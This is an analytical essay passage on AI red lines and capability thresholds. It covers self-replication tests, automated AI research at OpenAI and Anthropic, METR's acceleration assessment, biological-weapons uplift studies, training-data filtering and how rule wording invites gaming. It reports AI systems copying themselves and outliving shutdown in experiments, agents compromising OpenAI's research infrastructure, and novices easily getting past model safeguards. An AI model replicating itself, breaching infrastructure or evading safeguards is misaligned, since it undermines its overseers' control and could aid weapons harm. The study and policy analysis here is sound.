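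OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models than these and reported that those models could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues chose models that anyone can download, because a model that exists only on its developer's servers cannot make an independent copy of itself without first getting its own weights. They also changed the harness somewhat, so the models alone may not explain why their results differed from the companies'. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

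Whether this crossed the red line depends on what counts as self-replication. The researchers told the systems to copy themselves and provided the equipment. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, and they aren't seen as a takeover risk. To escape its developer's control, an AI system would also have to obtain weights that the company was guarding, find computers to run on, and keep people from switching it off. The Fudan team tested very little of this. In one additional trial, a system left behind a copy that survived the original's shutdown, but only because the researchers had set it up to do so.

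The team replies that earlier evaluators had tested separate parts of the task, while it tested the whole task from start to finish. It could add that the Beijing scientists wrote about what a system is *able* to do, and that a system that copies itself when told to presumably has the ability. But the scientists also made an exception for human approval, and an order to replicate is surely approval. The systems had approval but no assistance, and the Beijing wording does not clearly allow or forbid that combination. The result probably shows that one necessary part of the feared ability was already common by late 2024, which is less alarming than the paper's title.

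The UK's AI Security Institute tested more of the steps in self-replication with RepliBench (2025), a benchmark with 20 groups of tasks that cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. At the end of 2025, it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years. Today's leading models are much more capable than any tested in these studies.

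The Fudan team chose what to measure because of the red line and announced the result in terms of it. But the researchers wanted to warn people, and they tested models that Meta and Alibaba had already released for other purposes. There is no sign that either company had trained its model to copy itself. The ability seems to have come with general skill at operating a computer, which customers want.

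### An old goal

Self-improvement was a goal of AI research long before anyone proposed to forbid it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester included it among the topics in their proposal for the summer workshop that gave AI its name.

I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about computer Go in 1965, published the best-known argument about self-improvement the same year, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

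Good's argument shows how an intelligence explosion could start, but its weak point is the assumption that each improvement will lead to another of similar size. If every step is much harder than the one before, progress may slow even as the machines get better at research, so the argument doesn't show how long the explosion would continue.

Good presented the ultraintelligent machine as both a danger and a goal. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

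### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI announced a version of this goal in July 2023, eight months before the Beijing meeting, when it said it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on AI safety. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman promised an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information wrote at the time that AI able to improve itself had long been "the holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

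These goals are close to abilities that developers had already described as dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic set a capability threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A year later OpenAI announced a rather similar ability as a goal, though its intern would work under human direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's own safety framework has High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement, and OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

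| Company | What it wants | What it has treated as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | High: the equivalent of a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI that helps to build its successors | A model that could stand in for all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI contributions that double the pace of progress |

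OpenAI's goal probably resembles an item on its rival's list of dangers because people at both companies were thinking about replacing research staff and naturally began with the most junior. Nothing OpenAI has said suggests that it copied the goal from the list, and its 2023 plan came first.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, who had helped make CICERO and now worked at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

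Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured progress and graded the result. The complaint is fair, and several of OpenAI's figures show only how much its staff use AI. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day by mid-August, and agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The figures on success are more informative. Agents got better at tasks of every difficulty between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. These results seem to fit the description of an intern, and OpenAI had promised only that for 2026.

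OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It had recent reason for caution, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. After discovering this, it shut down part of its training system on 20 July and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the affected training then fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so the total amount of such work was nearly unchanged.

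### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to automate its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing for its stock market listing as a plan to "close the loop" through recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

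*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it does not seem close to having one. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

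METR, the evaluation organisation, spent eleven weeks between August and October investigating how close Anthropic was to AI self-improvement. It studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

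The figure of two is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and it gets 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. The result is also weak evidence about open-ended work, because most of the tasks have clear answers. Still, outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

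Much of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that a detailed account of how it reached a dangerous level would help competitors reach that level too. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so the public can't tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety.

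Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but the company's position changed within weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. The estimates were too rough to distinguish this reliably from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

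On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. It makes sense for a threshold to cover expected progress, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, that research is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

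Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include recording critical development work, improving security and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. It said it could not commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

There is little sign that Anthropic used the threshold as advertising, though a company about to sell shares might well like investors to know that AI has doubled its speed. Anthropic disclosed the decision among the risk warnings in an amendment to a legal filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The doubling would have been attractive even without a threshold, because a company whose research goes twice as fast can expect to pull ahead of its rivals.

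### How much faster the researchers must work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before the company said so. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed.

Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods. Suppose that better methods normally account for a share *s* of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the total pace requires methods to improve *m* times as fast, where

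(1 − *s*) + *sm* = 2, so *m* = (1 + *s*)/*s*.

If *s* is a half, *m* is 3, and if *s* is two thirds, *m* is 2.5. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the speed of progress on methods grows with the square root of the work. Researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times as much work.

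Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence on speed-up from Mythos "extremely limited". Still, if computing power matters at all, a threshold that sounds like a modest doubling describes a company where AI already does much of the work.

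Cotra's calculation is also relevant to Good's argument, because if ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep increasing its contribution just to maintain the new pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis as well.

### Tests that developers want to pass

Developers have usually wanted their models to score low on evaluations of dangerous weapons-related capabilities. They have mixed incentives on tests of AI research ability, because a high score means a model may need stronger safeguards but also that it is useful to the company's staff.

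METR's RE-Bench (2024) compares AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended research engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the most accurate models. At launch, the best system earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. In PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, systems must reproduce the results of 20 recent research papers. The best system scored 21% at launch, while doctoral students scored 41% on part of the test after two days' work.

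The developers of these tests presented them at least partly as warnings of danger. OpenAI suggested that PaperBench could help to apply the thresholds in its own safety framework and in those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI also published MLE-bench with a scoring program and a leaderboard, and the test clearly became a goal for other developers, who soon competed on it. In 2025 a team at Google introduced an agent called MLE-STAR and advertised that it won medals in nearly two thirds of the contests in a smaller version of the benchmark. The team wanted to automate the building of machine-learning models for ordinary users, and MLE-bench was a convenient way to show success.

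Capability tests give less warning as models' scores rise. By early 2026 Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, according to a discussion by wunan and others on the forum LessWrong. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

METR has therefore added longer and less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are harder to train for because a computer can't mark them instantly. That makes them better warnings, but they are slower and more expensive, and the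 results depend on the judges' taste.

### Did warnings recruit the builders?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI researcher who has warned for about two decades that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark is poor evidence by itself, because Altman was at least half teasing a prominent critic and was writing after ChatGPT's success.

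DeepMind's founders developed their interest in AI independently of Yudkowsky. Shane Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and Demis Hassabis had been working with games and AI since his teens. But few investors took the subject seriously in 2010. That year both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped found. There they met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology.

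People who worried about AI helped DeepMind get started, but some of them were also enthusiasts. Yudkowsky set up his institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, and only later turned to warning about it. It is hard to say whether an investor at his conference was responding to AI's danger or its promise.

The evidence about OpenAI is better because some of it predates the company. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on its dangers. That May he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened in December with Altman and Musk as its chairmen. The email became public years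 later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Altman had little reason to invent this motive in a private email, though he may have chosen an argument he knew would appeal to Musk. Either way, the danger was part of the reason for starting the company. Former OpenAI staff reasoned similarly when they founded Anthropic in 2021, arguing that if powerful AI was coming anyway, developers who cared about safety should be among the leaders.

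The founding of OpenAI is probably the best evidence in the history of AI that a warning can attract people who then build what it warns about. It resembles Merton's example of two nations that each arm because they expect the other to. But Altman and Musk were responding to a forecast that someone else would build dangerous AI, and nobody had yet proposed a credible ban. Altman's argument for starting a competitor would have been much weaker if he had believed that governments could stop Google.

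Without the warnings, OpenAI might well not have existed in 2015, and the race between companies might have begun later. Google and others would still have developed larger neural networks. The warnings probably changed who built the leading models and how soon, but businesses would have wanted them anyway.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, much like Good's ultraintelligent machine. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio was among the first to sign.

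Several companies were already pursuing superintelligence when the statement came out, so it does not appear to have made superintelligence a target. The campaigners were objecting to plans that companies had published. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that it would have a single goal and a single product. Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. In June 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, a superintelligence research company.

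Several other developments came soon after the statement but don't seem to have been responses to it. OpenAI announced its dates for the intern and the automated researcher on 28 October, six days after the statement, probably because it was presenting its new corporate structure that day. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team on 6 November, shortly after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI by itself. David Silver, who had led the research on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in early 2026 to build superintelligence at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. In April 2025 he had already argued publicly for the company's approach, in which AI systems learn mainly from their own experience.

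In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also announced its automated intern in September, but it had set that deadline eleven months earlier.

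The Act has not become law, and three months is too short to judge whether it has influenced anyone's plans. Companies would still have strong reasons to automate research if Sanders and Casar withdrew it. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and help solve safety problems, and Anthropic has told investors that it must not fall behind. Self-replication offers no comparable profit. Although it appears in the same sentence of the Beijing statement and in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, no leading developer has announced a date for achieving it.

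## Biological and chemical weapons: thresholds reached without being sought

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it might have reached a capability threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did the same in July. No leading developer has announced a date for a model that can help someone make such weapons, and no legitimate customer would pay for one. These cases suggest that developers also gain abilities they don't aim for, which makes it harder to stay below their thresholds.

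### Wanting models that know biology

Weapons work and ordinary science draw on much of the same knowledge. Someone developing a vaccine or a biological weapon has to understand how a virus spreads and work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore lists biological and chemical capabilities as a source of discoveries as well as a risk of severe harm. Anthropic says that companies and researchers use Claude to analyse biological data and design experiments, and that malicious people could misuse "the same capabilities".

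This ability was not entirely accidental. Developers wanted models that were good at biology and got them, though they never asked for a weapons adviser. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, mention a benchmark of practical virology troubleshooting on which the leading reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

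An experiment with much simpler models shows how general improvement can also improve an unwanted ability. A *protein language model* treats a protein as a string of letters, each standing for one building block, and learns to fill in missing letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at several sizes, removing every viral protein from the training data for some of them. They checked how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 being perfect agreement. Growing from 8 million weights to 3 billion raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although its training data contained no viral proteins.

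The 36% is a rough estimate (range 13% to 60%), and related proteins from other organisms stayed in the data. Still, a developer who deliberately left viruses out would have got part of the improvement by building a bigger model.

### Precaution without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model was that capable. Its policy at the time required the stricter safeguards when this was in doubt. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic made the decision partly because novices in its own trials had done notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they had the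 model's help.

Anthropic had anticipated this and begun preparing safeguards although its previous model did not require them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, programs that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic wanted mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to answer a long series of forbidden questions, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits give staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers use some extra computing power and may block legitimate questions.

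OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for a user on a computer, as having reached its High threshold in biology. That threshold is the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* says the company did so without "definitive evidence" that the product had this ability. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) lists the resulting safeguards, which include refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. One OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

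The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT Agent scored about the same on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3. Its rating was therefore probably due more to growing caution, or to an agent's ability to do more with the same knowledge, than to a sudden increase in what the model knew.

Both companies accepted extra burdens that they could have argued their way out of, and OpenAI did so again with its cybersecurity rating in 2026. Perhaps they also liked the publicity, since a drug company might take a High rating in biology as a sign of skill. But that rating is a weaker advertisement than the one in cybersecurity, where defenders openly want a model that can find and exploit flaws.

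### Novices with and without a model

Experiments with untrained people can test whether these models help them. Researchers give one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, and call the difference the model makes *uplift*.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a study on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look slightly better by comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

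The results were much less dramatic in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus, with no instruction except safety training. Four of the 77 participants with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

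That looks like no uplift, but the trial was too small to rule uplift out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

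The two studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the gap between their results comes mostly from the difference in tasks. A model can tell a novice which answer is right, but it is worse at teaching manual skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many novices also used the models poorly. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, and in the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one.

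Hong and colleagues tested the models with their safety classifiers switched off, so their trial is fairly direct evidence about Claude Opus 4 without its ASL-3 classifiers. It suggests that Anthropic took its precaution early, at least for a beginner working alone. But precautions are supposed to be taken early, and the leading models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

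### Keeping the knowledge out

Classifiers and refusals are meant to block access to dangerous knowledge, but they leave it in the model. With *data filtering*, the developer removes texts about dangerous subjects before training, so that the model never learns about them. Filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can delete a classifier and can retrain a model not to refuse.

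In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then picked out the ones that were really about dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training. Even the cruder version, which removed every flagged document, cut only about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did badly on questions related to biological threats, but no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

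The results companies have published are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that Anthropic's filter cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, while the model kept its useful abilities. On a test where guessing scores 25%, a cut of that size would take a model from 40% to 35%.

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and parts of words, which did less damage to everything else than filtering whole documents. For their largest models, the filter was equivalent to cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing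 viral proteins hurt larger models more, but a single family of viruses accounted for most of the damage.

The weakness of filtering training data is that someone else can later teach the model what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant texts, more than ten times as many as models whose makers had added safeguards afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a retraining run of this length would cost less than $100. For their own largest protein model, $47 to $79 of computing time restored what filtering had removed. An attacker also needs the missing data and some skill at training models, which may well be bigger obstacles than the money.

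A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. The filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can supply the passage, a person could have found it without the model. This argument is fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that can read fifty papers and work out how they fit together, an ability scientists want it to have.

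Some developers filter their training data anyway. The makers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 left many viruses out of the data for the versions they released. OpenAI filtered the data for the open model it released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies could certainly afford thorough filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do it. Filtering seems worth the cost, though it will remain most effective in models that outsiders cannot retrain.

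### Who else hears the warning

When a company announces that its model might help a novice make a biological weapon, would-be attackers can read the announcement too. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this danger an *attention hazard*, a risk that comes from merely drawing attention to especially powerful ideas or data, even when they are already known. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find a good one. Defenders who talk constantly about one of them do part of that search for him.

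The best-documented example comes from al-Qaeda. After the fall of Kabul in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers there that had reportedly belonged to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message found on them, dated 15 April 1999, to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader. Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons and was struck by how dangerous they were. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda's programme began the next month.

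This is better evidence of motive than almost anything in the history of chess or Go, because Zawahiri was writing privately, before he had achieved anything, and had no reason to give his enemies credit. He may have been thinking of the US defense secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

Al-Qaeda most likely wanted weapons of mass destruction already, and Western warnings helped it to choose which kind. The message does not show that the warnings created that desire. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, dates the group's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center says that al-Qaeda stepped up its chemical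 and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that American concern "prompted" the programme, which is probably too strong.

The effort also achieved little, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain, and the second had to abandon his laboratory when the US-led invasion began.

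Lewis and colleagues mention a second case that is more troubling for anyone who drafts red lines. They say that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and set out to develop them. They give this claim only half a sentence, but if they are right, a prohibition did more than a warning to create a target, this time for a government with the means to pursue it.

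Withholding dangerous information can also do harm. Bostrom himself notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices a secret may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. This also kept other laboratories from looking for one. When some of those laboratories finally obtained samples, their results indicated that existing antitoxins did work. By contrast, Australian researchers published their finding in 2001 that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice, and some experts credited them with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

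Warnings about AI have helped defenders and would-be regulators in a similar way. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof and for disclosing its reasoning. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) used companies' own statements to argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. Nobody outside the companies could have made that case if Anthropic and OpenAI had added their safeguards without saying so.

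One failed programme does not outweigh this, particularly since the general idea that AI might help with biological weapons has been in the newspapers for years. Exaggeration is harder to justify, because it attracts the same attention and gives defenders worse information. Bain and Cirincione (2006) complained of the "pervasive exaggeration of the bioterrorism threat" in the years after Cohen's broadcast.

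Zawahiri told Atif that looking for a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, but for two years al-Qaeda failed to find one who could do the job. The warnings of the 1990s did little harm because expertise was so scarce. A model that could take the specialist's place would make even those old warnings, which can't be withdrawn, more dangerous.

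## How the wording of red lines and thresholds changes what they invite

People who write rules about AI can't take back Cohen's broadcast, but they can choose the wording of the next rule. That wording affects who might want to reach the line, who might try to stay just below it, and whether outsiders can tell where a model stands relative to it.

### One concern, five wordings

Suppose a government worries that AI could let someone with little training black out a city by breaking into the computers that run its power grid. It could write at least five different rules (the numbers are invented):

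1. *Forbidden capability.* Nobody may build an AI system that is able to shut down a power grid.
2. *Forbidden act.* An AI system must never enter a power company's computers without the company's permission, whoever asks it to.
3. *Benchmark trigger.* A developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that succeeds in at least 20 of 40 simulated attacks on a grid.
4. *Risk limit.* No release may raise the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points.
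5. *Computing limit.* Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations until a regulator has approved the safety plan.

| Wording | Who might aim at it | Who could stay just under it | How to check it | What follows a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden capability | Armies, criminals and anyone who wants to be first | A developer that avoids looking for the ability | Experts try to draw the ability out | The developer must withdraw or retrain the model |
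| Forbidden act | People who want the blackout itself | A developer whose system does everything except the last step | Attempts to trick the system, then logs and investigations | Penalties and repairs |
| Benchmark trigger | Developers who want a score to advertise | Developers who want to avoid the safeguards | Run the test | Safeguards first, then release |
| Risk limit | Hardly anyone | A developer with optimistic estimates | Review the assumptions | The developer reduces the risk or holds the model back |
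| Computing limit | Perhaps companies that boast about size | Developers with more efficient methods | Count chips and hours | The developer waits for approval |

A red line that forbids a capability is closest to the old declared impossibilities, because it describes a feat that somebody could be the first to achieve. It is also very hard to check, since testers who can't get a model to cause a simulated blackout may just have given it the wrong tools. Two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so an unchanged model could pass an inspection and become illegal a week later because someone improved its harness. The rule would also outlaw the models most wanted by power companies' own security staff, who find weak points by trying to break in.

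A rule that forbids an act avoids that problem, because the company can give its staff permission. Like the rules on impersonation, it leaves developers with the ability they wanted, and nobody gains much prestige by breaking it. But it does little about people who download a model's weights and train away its refusals.

Chance alone can put a model on the wrong side of even a precise benchmark trigger. Suppose a rule requires safeguards when a model succeeds in at least 20 of 40 simulated attacks. A model that succeeds 55% of the time on average will still score below 20 in about 21% of runs. If the runs are independent, a developer that takes the test five times and reports the lowest score has about a 70% chance of avoiding the safeguards. The rule therefore has to set the number of runs in advance and specify which of them count.

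The risk limit is closest to what the government cares about. Regulators in other industries use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite an American limit for aircraft of one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. AI has few past incidents to count, so an estimate depends mostly on risk models and expert opinion, and a developer can get the answer it wants by choosing its experts.

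One suggested remedy is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. This works only if the assessors are independent. If an attack has five steps and each assessor lowers their estimate by a fifth, the estimated probability of the whole attack falls by about two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and no single estimate looks dishonest.

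A developer could also stay under the risk limit by adding risk in small amounts. Twenty releases, each adding 0.09 percentage points, would all be allowed, though together they would add 1.8 points. Whether this works depends on the baseline used to measure added risk, and Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether that baseline should include the AI systems already in use. They see a worse problem if it includes the systems competitors are expected to release, because each company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

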